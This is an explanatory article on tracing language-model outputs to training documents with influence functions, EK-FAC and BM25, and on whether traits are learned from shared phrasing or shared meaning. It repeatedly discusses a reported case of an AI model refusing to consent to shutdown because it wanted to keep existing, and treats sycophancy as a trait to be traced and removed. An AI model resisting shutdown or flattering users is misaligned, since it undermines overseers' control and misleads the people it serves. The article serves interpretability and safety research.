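# Shared words or shared meaning: what influential training documents have in common with a language model's output

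## How an output is traced to training documents

Training data attribution estimates how much each training document contributed to a given output or behaviour of a model. In one well-known case, a user asked an AI assistant to consent to being shut down, and it refused, replying that it would rather go on existing and learning. *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (Grosse, Bae and colleagues, 2023) ranked training documents by their effect on that reply and found that the results depended on the size of the model. For a model with 810 million parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), the top documents shared words such as "continue" and "existing" with the reply but were almost unrelated to its subject. For a model with 52 billion parameters, the top document was a scene of fiction in which a computer named Hal pleads with a spaceship's crew to stay.

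Anthropic's *Tracing model outputs to the training data* (2023), a plain-language companion to that paper, explains why the contrast matters. If a model answered by splicing together training passages, its influential documents should express nearly the same thoughts as the answer. Documents related to the answer only by theme would suggest that the model had acquired more general concepts. The same question arises for traits, which are broad tendencies that appear across many prompts, such as sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) or resistance to shutdown. A developer who wants to train a trait out of a model needs to know whether to look for certain phrases or for a whole class of stories.

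### The influence function

A query is the text whose sources a researcher wants to find, usually a prompt and the model's completion. A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or word fragments, and assigns a probability to every possible next token. Multiplying the probabilities of the completion's tokens gives the probability of the whole completion. A document's influence is the estimated change in the logarithm of that probability if the training data contained one more copy of the document, or if training gave the document more weight.

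The obvious way to measure a document's influence on an output is to retrain the model with the document added or removed, but that takes one training run per document. Even limited validation by retraining took about 5,700 GPU-hours in *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* (2026), a study of how models generalize grammar. Influence functions estimate the influence without retraining. They come from the robust statistics of the 1970s, and Koh and Liang brought them to deep learning in 2017.

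The derivation is short. Training looks for parameters θ at which the average loss is as low as possible, where the loss on a document is minus the log-probability that the model gives its tokens. At the minimum, the slope of the average loss is zero. Now give document d a tiny extra weight ε. The minimum moves by some amount Δθ, and the slope must be zero at the new spot as well, so HΔθ + ε∇L(d) = 0. Solving for Δθ, multiplying by the query's own slope and dividing by ε gives the influence:

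$$I(d) = -\,\nabla f(\theta)^{\top}\; H^{-1}\; \nabla L(d,\theta)$$

The factor ∇L(d, θ) is the document's gradient, a list with one entry per parameter. It points towards higher loss, so the minus sign reverses it to give the direction and size of the parameter change that makes the document more likely. The factor ∇f(θ) is the gradient of the query's log-probability, and it points towards making the completion more likely. The ⊤ means multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up the products. With the minus sign included, the result is large when changing the same parameters in the same direction makes both the document and the completion more likely.

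The inverse of H, the Hessian, comes between the two gradients. H is a table of how sharply the average training loss curves in each direction. Where the loss curves sharply, a small step makes predictions on the rest of the training data much worse, so one extra document cannot move the model far. For example, suppose a model has two parameters and the query's gradient is (2, 1). Document A pushes the parameters by (2, 0) and document B by (0, 2). Without H, A scores 4 and B scores 2. If the curvature is 10 along the first parameter and 1 along the second, A's score drops to 0.4 while B's stays at 2, so B ranks above A. When Grosse and colleagues left H out, the top-ranked documents had no noticeable relationship to the queries.

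They report influence on a scale where 1 means that adding one copy of the document raises the log-probability of the completion by 1, which makes the completion e (about 2.72) times as likely. An influence of 0.1 makes it about 10.5 percent more likely. Values above 0.1 were rare in their searches, and none of the eight queries whose scores they plotted had a document above 1. A completion of a few sentences contains far more information than a score of 1 represents, so they infer that many documents contributed to each reply. The documents called influential are therefore those that contributed most, even though each contributed only a little.

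### A local estimate, not a retraining

The formula describes a vanishingly small change of weight, starting from the model as it stands. Training again from scratch is a different experiment, and in neural networks the two often disagree. Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022), in *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?*, compared them. Influence scores matched retraining well for logistic regression, a simple model whose loss has a single lowest point. They matched badly for neural networks, mostly for these reasons:

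- A network that starts from random parameters may settle in a different minimum from the one the formula starts at.
- The calculation adds a "damping" term to H, because H may otherwise have no inverse. Damping works like a penalty on moving away from the trained parameters.
- Developers usually stop training before the minimum, so retraining changes the model partly by training it for longer.

Errors from treating the change as linear and from solving the equations approximately were at least ten times smaller in most networks. Bae and colleagues conclude that influence functions are fairly accurate estimates of a different quantity, the proximal Bregman response function. This is the change in the model when a document gains or loses weight while a penalty keeps the parameters and predictions close to where they were.

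That is good enough for spotting mislabelled examples, but it limits what the scores can show about traits. Grosse and colleagues expect their scores to miss large reorganizations of a network during training, so the ranking might barely reflect a trait that arose through one. They also analysed pretrained models, which have been through only the first, large stage of training on general text. The reply about shutdown came from an assistant that had also been fine-tuned, in later and smaller stages that shape behaviour. The scores can therefore help explain how the model became able to produce such a reply, but are much less useful for explaining why the finished assistant produced it.

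Recent tests give further reason for caution. In *From Reweighting to Rewriting*, Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026) used influence to pick the fine-tuning examples that should most help or hinder a model in declining unanswerable questions. They then retrained four models of roughly 1 to 7 billion parameters after either deleting those examples or doubling their weight. The effects were unstable and sometimes the opposite of what was predicted. In *Under the Influence*, Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) point out that a document may also score highly because of a feature that merely accompanies the one of interest. For example, a document might rank high for the shutdown reply because it is a polite first-person dialogue, rather than because of what it says about survival.

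### EK-FAC and the cost of searching

The Hessian has a row and a column for every parameter. For a model with 52 billion parameters, it has about 2.7 × 10²¹ entries, which no computer can store, let alone invert. Before 2023, the largest models anyone had applied influence functions to were image models with 300 million parameters. Grosse and colleagues applied them to a model with 52 billion by using an approximation called EK-FAC (eigenvalue-corrected Kronecker-factored approximate curvature), which Luo and colleagues still used in 2026.

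EK-FAC treats each layer of the network as independent of the others. Within a layer, it replaces the full table of curvatures with the product of two much smaller tables, one describing the layer's inputs and the other the gradients at its outputs. A layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs has a million weights, so its exact table would have a trillion entries, while the two smaller tables have a million each. EK-FAC then corrects the size of the curvature along each of the directions derived from the two smaller tables. Because the layers stay separate, researchers can split a score into a share for each layer.

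Other approximations are cruder. According to Sindlinger and colleagues, GradSim ignores the curvature and compares compressed gradients, while TrackStar estimates the curvature from how the entries of those compressed gradients vary together.

Besides the curvature calculation, the formula's other large computation is a gradient for every candidate document. Computing these for the whole pretraining corpus would take about as much compute as pretraining did. To reduce this, Grosse and colleagues scanned a sample of at least 10 million stretches of text, 512 tokens each, and shared the computation among many queries. They also tried a filter that kept only the 10,000 texts with the best word match to the query. The filter takes little compute, but it biases the results, because a document that shares a theme but few words with the query may be removed before its influence is computed.

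### BM25 and lexical overlap

*On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (Schoenegger and Roth, 2026) sorts current attribution methods into four families by the information they use: gradients, the model's internal states, embeddings, and lexical overlap. An embedding is a list of numbers that a neural network assigns to a text, and two texts count as similar when their lists are close. Lexical overlap is the set of words or tokens that a training document and a query share.

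A simple measure of overlap is the Dice coefficient: twice the number of distinct words two texts have in common, divided by the sum of their distinct word counts. It treats "the" and "shutdown" alike. BM25, the standard formula in text search, gives rare words more weight. Yang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Superintelligent Retrieval Agent*, write it as

$$\text{BM25}(q,d)=\sum_{w \in q}\log\!\left(1+\frac{N-n(w)+0.5}{n(w)+0.5}\right)\cdot\frac{f(w,d)}{f(w,d)+k_1\left(1-b+b\,\frac{|d|}{\text{avgdl}}\right)}$$

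where the sum runs over the words w of the query q. The logarithm measures rarity: N is the number of documents in the collection and n(w) the number that contain the word. The fraction rewards repetition, with diminishing returns, f(w, d) being the number of times the word occurs in document d. It also corrects for length, comparing the document's length |d| with the average, avgdl. The constants k₁ and b set the strength of these two adjustments. Nothing in the formula refers to a language model, which makes BM25 a useful baseline. If it finds the same documents as an influence function, the expensive method may be detecting little more than shared words.

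Take a toy collection of 1,000 documents with an average length of eight words, and a query made up of the words "I", "continue" and "existing". Say that 600 documents contain "I", 50 contain "continue" and 20 contain "existing". With natural logarithms the rarity weights come to 0.51, 2.99 and 3.89. Now compare two documents of eight words each:

- Document A: "The parish will continue under its existing rules."
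- Document B: "Please, I am begging you, leave me on."

Both documents have average length, so with k₁ = 1.5 a word that occurs once keeps 1/(1 + 1.5) = 0.4 of its weight. Document A, the note about parish rules, scores 0.4 × (2.99 + 3.89) = 2.75. Document B, the plea against being switched off, shares only the word "I" and scores 0.4 × 0.51 = 0.20, so A's score is more than thirteen times as high.

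### Levels of relatedness

"Shares words" and "shares meaning" are too coarse to describe how the training documents at the top of an influence ranking relate to an output. The table below separates seven relations, using the query "Mara has 12 clips and loses a third of them. How many are left?" and the completion "8".

| Relation to the query | Example of a training document |
|---|---|
| Same string | A worksheet that prints the problem word for word |
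| Shared words | "The keeper clips a third of the bird's feathers." |
| Paraphrase | "Of Mara's dozen hair grips, one in three has gone missing. What remains?" |
| Same procedure | "A tank holds 30 litres and a fifth leaks out. How much water does it still hold?" |
| Same theme | An article on how children learn fractions |
| Same content in another language | "Mara hat 12 Klammern und verliert ein Drittel davon. Wie viele bleiben übrig?" |
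| Same format only | "In which year did Henry VIII die? 1547." |

Semantic influence is influence that persists when the document and the query are related in meaning but share few tokens. Paraphrase, procedure, theme and translation can all produce it. So can a shared format, which is the easiest of these relations to overlook. Schoenegger and Roth compared which fine-tuning examples different methods treat as similar, and found safety refusals grouped with statements of a model's knowledge cutoff date, which share a type of response but no topic. BM25, by contrast, often matched examples because they contained the same prompt template.

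The relations also overlap. The German version of the problem still shares "Mara" and "12" with the original, and most paraphrases keep some of the original words. According to *Task-Oriented Paraphrase Analytics* (2024), no definition of paraphrase is universally accepted. Some linguists require the same meaning in different wording, others an approximately similar meaning, and some only that the sentences appear in similar contexts. *Paraphrasing, textual entailment, and semantic similarity above word level* (2022) places 25 paraphrase types on a continuum from identical text to entailment, where one sentence merely follows from the other. Even a change from "failed" to "failure" counts as one of the types.

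Shared words are also evidence of shared meaning. For *What Makes Sentences Semantically Related?*, Abdalla, Vishnubhotla and Mohammad (2021) had English speakers judge which of 5,500 sentence pairs were closer in meaning. Word overlap alone, measured by the Dice coefficient, correlated at 0.57 with their judgments. A measure based on word embeddings, which also counts related words, reached only 0.61. The researchers chose pairs with widely varying overlap, so the exact figures would differ on ordinary text, but there is no reason to expect the link to disappear. An influential document that shares words with a query may therefore rank where it does because of the words, the meaning, or both. To tell which, a researcher needs documents in which only the words or only the meaning has been changed.

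## Three accounts of how a trait is learned, and what each predicts

How models acquire traits determines what such altered documents could reveal about a trait. A trait may be a large set of continuations, each following particular phrasings (the phrasing account). It may be a shared internal representation, such as a character, that any document on the right theme strengthens (the persona account). Or models may pick up a trait from statistical regularities in text that no reader would connect with it (the hidden-signal account). These labels are not standard terms.

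### The phrasing account

On the phrasing account, a sycophantic model has learned which replies tend to follow particular openings, such as "I love it" after "Here is my poem" or "Absolutely" after "Does my plan make sense?". It has no general tendency to flatter. The behaviour looks broad only because the model has learned replies to thousands of openings, and a new prompt usually resembles some of them. In the extreme version, the model only splices training passages together, which Grosse and colleagues describe with the term "stochastic parrot".

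Some real behaviour looks like this. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) reports that Claude Haiku 4.5, when asked whether 3 + 5 = 8, confirmed the sum in its reasoning, called it incorrect in its answer, and called it correct again in the next line. The paper attributes this to a strong bias towards answering "no" to yes/no questions about simple arithmetic. Kulveit (2024), in *A Three Layer Model of LLM Psychology*, describes a "surface layer" of near-reflexes triggered by keywords, much as a person serving food may answer "enjoy your meal" with "you too". He bases this on long experience of talking to models, not on experiments. If sycophancy works this way, a developer could remove much of it by finding the phrases and rewriting them.

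### The persona account

Marks and colleagues argue instead that pretraining teaches a model to simulate many characters, or personas, because predicting what comes next in a novel or a forum thread requires keeping track of what the people in it believe, want and tend to do. Later training selects and refines one of these characters, the Assistant, whose traits largely determine how the finished system behaves. To predict the effect of a training example, they ask what sort of character would give that response to that prompt, and they expect training to make the Assistant more like that character. On this view, training on flattering book reviews would make a model more likely to flatter people about their business plans. A novel about a fawning courtier might do the same, even if it contained no phrase that an AI assistant would use.

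In one experiment that Marks and colleagues cite, researchers trained a model on many paraphrases of the statement that an AI assistant called Pangolin responds in German. When they told the model to respond as Pangolin, it answered in German, although the training had included no demonstrations of this. The training sentences were in English, so they shared almost no words with the German answers they led to.

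*Story Imprinting* (2026) reports a similar result for preferences. The researchers fine-tuned the model Kimi-K2.6 on 4,000 stories in which a helper gives good advice on spreadsheets, but the helper's body language hints at a dislike of spreadsheets and a preference for comforting people. Afterwards the model chose a spreadsheet task over an emotional-support task with 16 percent probability, compared with 43 percent after neutral stories. No character stated the preference, so the model had no statement of it to copy.

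The account also requires models to represent traits internally. *Implicit Personality Representations in Humans and LLMs* (2026) found directions in models' internal activity that correspond to personality traits. The relations among these directions matched the relations among traits in human ratings of fictional characters. This is good evidence that models represent traits, but it doesn't show which documents strengthen them.

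This account has difficulty with behaviour that fits no character at all, such as the flip-flop over 3 + 5, or some models' compliance with harmful requests when given nonsense strings. Marks and colleagues reply that the model is still simulating the Assistant but doing it badly, as a weak author may fail to write a clever character. That is plausible for arithmetic, but it makes the account harder to test, since almost any odd behaviour could count as a bad performance. Marks and colleagues are unsure how complete the account is.

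Arbitrary quirks pose the other difficulty. In a further experiment in *Story Imprinting*, helpful human characters began talking about bees whenever someone told them not to do something, and the Assistant picked up the habit. Probably no character from pretraining behaves like this. The researchers suggest instead that the model's internal state when a helpful character hears "don't" in a story resembles its state when the Assistant hears "don't" in a chat, so whatever followed in the story also follows in the chat. This is still a shared representation, but it need not be a coherent persona.

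### The hidden-signal account

In *Subliminal Learning*, Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025) found that a model came to prefer owls after training on number sequences generated by another model that preferred owls. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) attributes such effects to LoRA, a common fine-tuning method that needs relatively little compute.

Ordinary text might carry signals of this kind too. *Experiences Build Characters* (2026) looked for the causes of personality changes in models that had continued pretraining on text from different fields. The researchers measured features of the text such as the share of commands, the variety of words and the average sentence length. The results only weakly support the idea. The scientific and mathematical text had the highest share of commands, nearly double that of the other fields. The researchers expected the model trained on it to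 score high on extraversion, but it did not. The fields also differ in subject matter, so a link between a statistic and a trait could have another cause.

If this account is right for some trait, reading the influential documents will not help a developer, because there is nothing in them to notice. The developer would have to compare the statistics of whole datasets, or find out who or what wrote the text.

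### The predictions side by side

The table gives each account's prediction for what happens when researchers alter or remove the documents behind a trait. Reversed word order means the part of a document resembling the model's response comes before the part resembling the prompt. Removal by keyword deletes every document that contains certain words, while removal by meaning deletes every document on the theme, whatever its wording.

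| Test | Phrasing account | Persona account | Hidden-signal account |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rewording | Effect shrinks as shared phrases disappear | Effect mostly survives | Effect disappears if the new wording erases the regularity |
| Reversed word order | Effect mostly disappears, because the cue no longer comes before the response | Effect mostly survives if the text still depicts the same character | Word counts survive, sequences do not |
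| Translation | Little effect beyond names and numbers | Effect survives if the model represents both languages together | Effect mostly disappears, except for features such as sentence length |
| Larger model | Word matches still rank highest | Thematic documents gain on word matches | No clear prediction |
| Removal by keyword | Trait weakens sharply | Trait mostly survives | Trait survives |
| Removal by meaning | Trait weakens only as far as the deleted documents contained the phrases | Trait weakens sharply | Trait survives, unless the regularity happens to go with the theme |

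No single test settles which account is right. If a document loses its effect after rewording, the cause may be the loss of particular phrases or of a regularity, and only removal by keyword would distinguish the two. A failed translation test is even weaker evidence, because a model could have separate representations of a flatterer in English and German, and the persona account would then hold within each language.

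The accounts can also be true together. Kulveit places a "character layer" beneath the reflexes and thinks it often overrides them. For example, Claude may open with stock cautious phrases on a sensitive topic and then respond more naturally once it has some context. Similarly, a sycophantic model might have learned to say "Great question!" from the wording of its training documents, while its reluctance to contradict users comes from something more general. In such cases, the useful question is how much of a trait each mechanism explains.

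### What a ranking can show

It is tempting to read the answer off an influence ranking, taking word matches at the top as support for the phrasing account and shared themes as support for the persona account. Neither inference is safe. Consider an invented corpus in which two groups of documents raise the log-probability of a sycophantic reply:

| Group | Documents | Influence of each | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
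| Share the query's phrasing | 100 | 0.05 | 5 |
| Share only its theme | 1,000,000 | 0.00002 | 20 |

Each word match has 2,500 times the influence of a thematic document, so the top 100 documents are all word matches. But the thematic documents together contribute four times as much as the word matches. On these figures, deleting the top 100 would remove a fifth of the effect. The scores can be added, within the limits of the approximation, because the influence formula treats the change in the model as proportional to the change in a document's weight.

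Real measurements do not rule out such a case. For a model with 22 billion parameters, Grosse and colleagues found that the top 1 percent of scanned texts held between 12 and 52 percent of the total positive influence, depending on the query. If the invented corpus contained only the two groups above, its top 1 percent would hold about 21 percent, which is within that range. The researchers call their measure crude. It leaves out negative scores, so it overstates the contribution of the bulk of the texts when many small scores are mostly noise, and the true concentration may be higher. Still, the lists people read cover far less than 1 percent of the scanned texts. The top 100 from a scan of 10 million texts is 0.001 percent of them.

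Total influence scores can also be misleading, because influence measures what one more copy would add to the finished model, which may be much less than the earlier copies added. Suppose n thematic documents together add 0.04√n to the log-probability. A million of them add 40. One more adds 0.04/(2 × 1,000) = 0.00002, as in the table, so the million scores sum to 20, half of what the group contributed. Word matches may have diminishing returns too, and we can't tell from the scores alone which group they understate more.

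A better use of the scores is to compare averages over whole groups. If each score in the example has a random error of about 0.001, fifty times the influence of a thematic document, no ranking could pick out individual thematic documents. But averaging over a random sample of 100,000 of them would reduce the error to about 0.000003, small enough to detect an average influence of 0.00002. Averaging reduces only random error, so it will not help if the approximation is systematically biased towards word matches.

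Sindlinger and colleagues showed that average influence scores can give a very different picture from lists of the top-scoring sentences. They trained small language models with and without the sentences that contain a given grammatical pattern, so they knew from retraining which sentences mattered. In most comparisons, those sentences had higher influence scores on average than the rest of the corpus. The top ten were much less consistent. For phrases such as "there are few cars", up to 86 percent of the top ten contained the pattern. For reflexives, as in "the boy hurt himself", at most 30 percent did in the largest model, even though removing the reflexive sentences had reduced that model's accuracy to chance or below. Most of the other sentences in the top ten were still loosely relevant, such as "the boy hurt his knee". Someone who saw only the top ten for reflexives could easily have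 misjudged what the model had learned from.

A list full of thematic documents needs to be read just as carefully, because different explanations can produce the same list. Suppose the top documents for a model's refusal to be shut down are all stories about machines that plead for their lives. The model may represent self-preservation as a trait of the Assistant, or it may have learned only that machines in this situation tend to plead, and imitate those passages without any wider disposition. Grosse and colleagues favour imitation for their own role-playing examples because it is the simpler hypothesis and they saw no influential texts about complex planning. They also concede that planning ability might come from so many examples that none of them reaches the top. In the invented corpus, for example, a source spread over a million documents would be missing from the list even if those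 documents together had most of the influence.

A thematic match also does not establish that a document can teach the trait. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, ranked a million web documents by how strongly they activated internal features linked to harmful behaviour. The top documents were full of villains and domination. Fine-tuning on them did not reliably make models behave harmfully, but fine-tuning on model-written questions and answers based on the same content did. The ranking used activations rather than influence, but the difference between text that activates a model's features and text that changes its behaviour could affect any list that people judge by theme.

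Comparing the influential documents for several queries would be more informative than closely studying the list for one. If self-preservation is a single trait, the stories that influenced the shutdown reply should also make the model more likely to object to being replaced, or to copy itself to another server, in prompts that never mention shutdown. If a different set of stories influences each behaviour, imitation of particular situations is the better explanation.

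## Why gradients respond to shared words, and when they respond to meaning

An influence score is high when the document's gradient points the same way as the query's. Whether this requires shared words depends on which of the model's parameters the gradient covers. The simplest case is the model's last step, which turns its internal state into a prediction. If we leave out the curvature H for now, the score is the dot product of the two gradients. Both can be gradients of the loss, because the query's log-probability is minus its loss, and that minus sign cancels the one in the influence formula.

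### The gradient at the output matrix

At each position in a text, a language model condenses the text so far into a list of numbers, the hidden state h. The output matrix W has one row for each token in the vocabulary, called that token's output vector. The dot product of a token's output vector and h is the token's score, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities p that add up to 1. If the next token in the text is y, the loss at this position is −log p(y).

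Raising the score of a token v increases the loss at a rate of p(v), because it draws probability away from y. Raising the score of y itself has the same effect but also lowers the loss at a rate of 1. The slope of the loss with respect to the scores is therefore p − e_y, where e_y has a 1 for token y and a 0 for every other token. This is the prediction error. Each score is an output vector times h, so the gradient for the whole matrix is

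$$\nabla_W L = (p - e_y)\,h^{\top}$$

This is a table in which each entry multiplies one number from the error by one number from the hidden state. Multiplying two such tables entry by entry and adding up the results gives a sum that splits in two:

$$\langle \nabla_W L_q, \nabla_W L_d\rangle = \big[(p_q - e_{y_q})\cdot(p_d - e_{y_d})\big]\times\big[h_q\cdot h_d\big]$$

The first factor is the similarity between the prediction errors and the second is the similarity between the hidden states. Ran, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Sketching the Readout of Large Language Models for Scalable Data Attribution*, prove the identity and build an attribution method on it. Multiplying out the first factor shows why words matter so much:

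$$p_q\cdot p_d \;-\; p_q(y_d)\;-\;p_d(y_q)\;+\;\mathbf{1}[y_q=y_d]$$

The last term is 1 if both texts have the same next token and 0 if they don't. For texts of more than one token, the full product is the sum of this calculation over every pair of positions, one from the query and one from the document.

### An example with four tokens

Suppose the vocabulary contains only "ship", "boat", "tax" and "the", and the model gives each a probability of 0.25. Suppose also that the query and the document have the same hidden state, and that the dot product of the two states is 1. The dot product of their gradients at the output matrix then equals the dot product of their errors. The query's next token is "ship", so its error is (−0.75, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25). If the document's next token is also "ship", the product is 0.5625 + 3 × 0.0625 = 0.75. If it is "boat", the document's error is (0.25, −0.75,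 0.25, 0.25) and the product is −0.25. The product is also −0.25 for "tax", so the gradients at the output matrix don't reflect that "boat" is closer in meaning to "ship" than "tax" is.

Two texts can score high with different next tokens if the model gives the same wrong token a high probability in both. If it gives "the" a probability of 0.9 in both places and splits the rest evenly, a query continuing with "ship" and a document continuing with "boat" score about 0.75, as much as the exact match above. A shared token also scores low if the model already gives it a high probability. If "ship" has a probability of 0.97 in both texts and the other tokens have 0.01 each, the match scores only 0.0012. Predictable words such as "of" therefore contribute little, much as BM25 gives common words little weight.

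The errors look different below the output matrix. To adjust the earlier layers, training passes the error back through the output vectors. The result is the average of all the output vectors, weighted by their predicted probabilities, minus the output vector of the token that actually came next. Let the output vectors be (1, 0) for "ship", (0.8, 0.6) for "boat", (0, −1) for "tax" and (0, 0) for "the". Their average is (0.45, −0.10), which gives these errors and scores:

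| Document's next token | Error after the output vectors | Score at the output matrix | Score below it |
|---|---|---|---|
| ship | (−0.55, −0.10) | 0.75 | 0.31 |
| boat | (−0.35, −0.70) | −0.25 | 0.26 |
| tax | (0.45, 0.90) | −0.25 | −0.34 |

"Boat" now counts almost as much as "ship" because their output vectors point in similar directions. Ran and colleagues report that related tokens tend to have more similar output vectors than unrelated ones. In the layers below the output, the gradient of each weight matrix is again an error times an input, but each layer transforms the error as it passes backward.

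Ran and colleagues' attribution method uses both kinds of error, each multiplied by the final hidden state. To illustrate the difference, they ranked seven short texts against the sentence "The cat is sleeping on the blanket", using a model with 410 million parameters. With the raw errors, "Feline dozing on coverlet" came sixth, behind "Cat food, blanket orders". With the errors passed through the output vectors, it rose to fourth, ahead of both texts that shared only words with the query. Even with the raw errors, "Kitten napping on throw" came second, so the hidden states must already have supplied some of the meaning. Seven texts are too few to show how often the difference between the two kinds of error matters.

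Suppose a flattering reply calls a poem "wonderful" and a training document calls one "delightful". At the output matrix, the two adjectives may count as unrelated or even opposed, while below it they can reinforce each other. A researcher who ranked documents by their influence at the output matrix alone could therefore conclude that sycophancy comes from particular phrases, even if the model had learned it more generally.

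### How much of the gradient lies at the output

Ran and colleagues measured each component's share of the gradient's energy, meaning its squared length. In the largest model they tested, with 32 billion parameters, the output matrix had 27.8 times the energy of the average layer. They also proved that this ratio must grow with depth under certain assumptions, mainly that the error shrinks as it passes back through the layers. For example, if each step back keeps at most half the energy, all the layers together have less than twice the energy of the top one, however many there are, so adding layers lowers the average.

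A plain gradient product over the whole model thus favours exact word matches, but how strongly is less clear. Ran and colleagues attribute about 30 percent of the total energy in typical large models to the output matrix, so most of it is elsewhere. Two gradients can also both be large at the output matrix and still have a product near zero.

The output matrix can't explain the word matches that Grosse and colleagues found in their 810-million-parameter model. They computed influence only for the multilayer perceptrons, the blocks in each layer that process one position at a time, and treated the embeddings and attention as fixed. The preference for shared words must therefore have come from the layers below the output matrix. One likely reason is that two identical tokens always have the same output vector, so an exact match still tends to get a high score in those layers, as "ship" does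 in the table. The inputs to the layers may also reflect wording.

### The input embedding layer

At the other end of the model, the input embedding table has one row of numbers for each token, and the model looks up the row whenever the token occurs. A text that doesn't contain a token never uses its row, so the gradient for that row is zero. The product of two texts' gradients is therefore a sum over the tokens they share:

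$$\sum_{w \,\in\, q\,\cap\, d} \frac{\partial L_q}{\partial E_w}\cdot\frac{\partial L_d}{\partial E_w}$$

where E_w is the row for token w. Without a shared token, the score is exactly zero, even for a perfect paraphrase.

*First is Better Than Last for Language Data Influence* (Yeh, Taly and colleagues, 2022) nevertheless recommended this layer. Researchers often used only the last layer to save compute, but the paper argued that scores computed there suffer from a "cancellation effect". Nearly every training example uses the last layer's parameters, and the examples push them in conflicting directions. The gradients are large but mostly cancel out, so many examples get high scores although they hardly changed the model. In a small news classifier, cancellation was stronger in the last layer, where the ratio of total gradient size to actual parameter movement during training was 2,966, against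 1,863 in the first. Gradients of different examples were also more alike in the last layer, with an average cosine similarity of 0.23 against 0.035 in the first.

They then deleted the most influential examples, retrained the model and measured how much its prediction for the correct class fell. For a classifier of toxic comments, the average fall was 0.100 with embedding-layer scores and 0.013 with last-layer scores. Plain word matching, used as a baseline in place of gradient similarity, produced a fall of 0.067, so much of the embedding-layer scores' advantage may come from word overlap. On a harder task, judging whether one sentence follows from another, the fall was only 0.004 with word matching but 0.198 with a version of the embedding-layer score.

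The embedding-layer score does better than word matching because the gradient for a shared word also depends on its context. In an example from Yeh and colleagues, the gradients for "not" had a similarity of 0.34 when two sentence pairs both used it to negate something, but −0.05 when one pair used it in "not only … but". There can also be some influence between texts with no words in common, because the models they used add the same start and end markers to every input, and the gradients for these markers reflect the whole text.

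To test this, they limited the search to the tenth of the training comments with the least word overlap. Deleting the top-ranked comments changed predictions only if the embeddings stayed frozen during training. When the embeddings could change, deleting the comments that any method chose made no difference. This suggests that comments with little word overlap had little effect on this classifier in ordinary training, and that choosing a different layer would not have helped.

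Vitel and Chhabra (2025), in *First is Not Really Better Than Last*, dispute the choice of layer. They added noise to the training data for eight language tasks, removed the 30 percent of examples with the worst influence scores and retrained. Across four models of up to 7 billion parameters, the middle attention layers gave the most useful scores, and the cancellation ratio did not reliably predict which layers would work. But finding bad training data is a different task from finding what shaped a particular prediction, so each paper could be right about its own task. Neither paper tested which documents shape a long generated reply.

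### Hidden states partly follow wording

It would be convenient if the error similarity measured words and the hidden-state similarity measured meaning. But hidden states are partly lexical too. Rizwan, Haider and colleagues (2026), in *On the Persistent Effects of Lexicality in Large Language Models*, tested this with triplets of sentences:

- Anchor: "A motorcycle is parked inside of a building."
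- Paraphrase: "The building contains the parked motorcycle."
- Distractor: "A motorcycle is parked outside of a building."

A layer passes if the anchor and the paraphrase are closer to each other than either is to the distractor. The researchers summarized each sentence by averaging its hidden states or taking the last one. They tested models from the Llama and Gemma families, along with two embedding models trained to judge similarity of meaning. Layers at every depth made errors that followed the wording, but later layers made fewer. The embedding models almost always passed when the distractor named a different person or thing, but struggled when it changed an attribute or a relation, such as "inside" to "outside".

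The errors were most common around the middle of the network, in the same layers where a simple classifier was least able to recover which token the model had read at a given position. A layer can therefore retain less information about the exact words without representing the meaning any better. This complicates the finding of Grosse and colleagues that influence in the middle layers tends to be more abstract. But the two studies measure different things, since Rizwan and colleagues compared summaries of whole sentences, while gradients use the state at each position. The distractors were also deliberately difficult, whereas most pairs of documents in a training corpus differ in both wording and meaning.

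Rizwan and colleagues edited single facts in a model by changing its weights, then asked about unrelated facts, using some prompts worded like the edited one and some worded differently. The model's top prediction changed for 56.6 percent of the similar prompts and 49.3 percent of the dissimilar ones, so spill-over was common even without shared wording. If training on flattering text spreads in a similar way, it should affect prompts with similar wording the most, but also affect others.

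### Similar answer formats

Leaving both token tables (the input embeddings and the output matrix) out of the calculation doesn't isolate meaning either. In *Form Over Content In Gradient-Based Data Attribution Methods*, Kim, Jung and colleagues (2026) wrote each of five question-answering benchmarks in seven answer formats, such as true/false, a choice of letters, or JSON, a structured data format. They then compared gradients from the body of the model, without the token tables.

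Gradients from different benchmarks with the same answer format had a cosine similarity of about 0.4, after a correction for noise. Gradients from the same questions in different kinds of format had a similarity of about 0. This held for eight models from four families, with 1 to 13 billion parameters. Shared answer tokens can't be the whole explanation, because formats with the same structure but different labels, such as "True/False" and "Yes/No", also had similar gradients. Kim and colleagues computed the loss only on the answers, which were mostly very short, so the format was unusually likely to dominate the gradients. They also point out that studies of pretraining documents concern a different kind of data.

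For fine-tuning data, though, this result is a serious concern. Kim and colleagues examined the examples chosen by LESS, a method that uses gradient similarity to select training data for a given task. For a multiple-choice test, LESS chose examples whose answer was a letter 3.7 times as often as random selection would have. A developer using such a method to find the source of sycophancy might retrieve short affirmative answers on any subject, whether or not they were sycophantic.

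### What curvature correction changes

Influence functions also include the inverse curvature between the two gradients. For one layer and one pair of positions, the simpler approximation that underlies EK-FAC turns the product into

$$\big(\delta_q^{\top} S^{-1}\delta_d\big)\times\big(a_q^{\top} A^{-1} a_d\big)$$

where a is the input to the layer and δ the error that arrives at its output. A and S are the two small tables that describe how inputs and errors vary across ordinary text. Their inverses shrink the directions that are large in almost every text and so give more weight to what is unusual.

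Suppose a layer's inputs have two entries. The first is usually about 10 in size and the second about 1, so the matrix A has 100 and 1 on its diagonal. The query's input is (10, 1), document A's is (10, 1) and document B's is (10, −1). The plain products are 101 and 99, so the two documents look almost equally similar to the query. After the correction, the products are 2 and 0. EK-FAC then adjusts the curvature for each combination of directions, so its scores no longer split exactly into two factors, but it still shrinks the common directions.

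EK-FAC increased word matching in a comparison by Grosse and colleagues. They ranked 100,000 texts for the 810-million-parameter model, once with EK-FAC and once with plain gradient products. For the shutdown reply, the top text under EK-FAC was about Spartan warriors and shared the phrase "as long as possible". The top text under plain products was a transcript of a craft tutorial with no visible relation to the reply. For a query about how economists measure inflation, 36 of the top 50 texts under EK-FAC contained a keyword from the query, compared with 10 under plain products.

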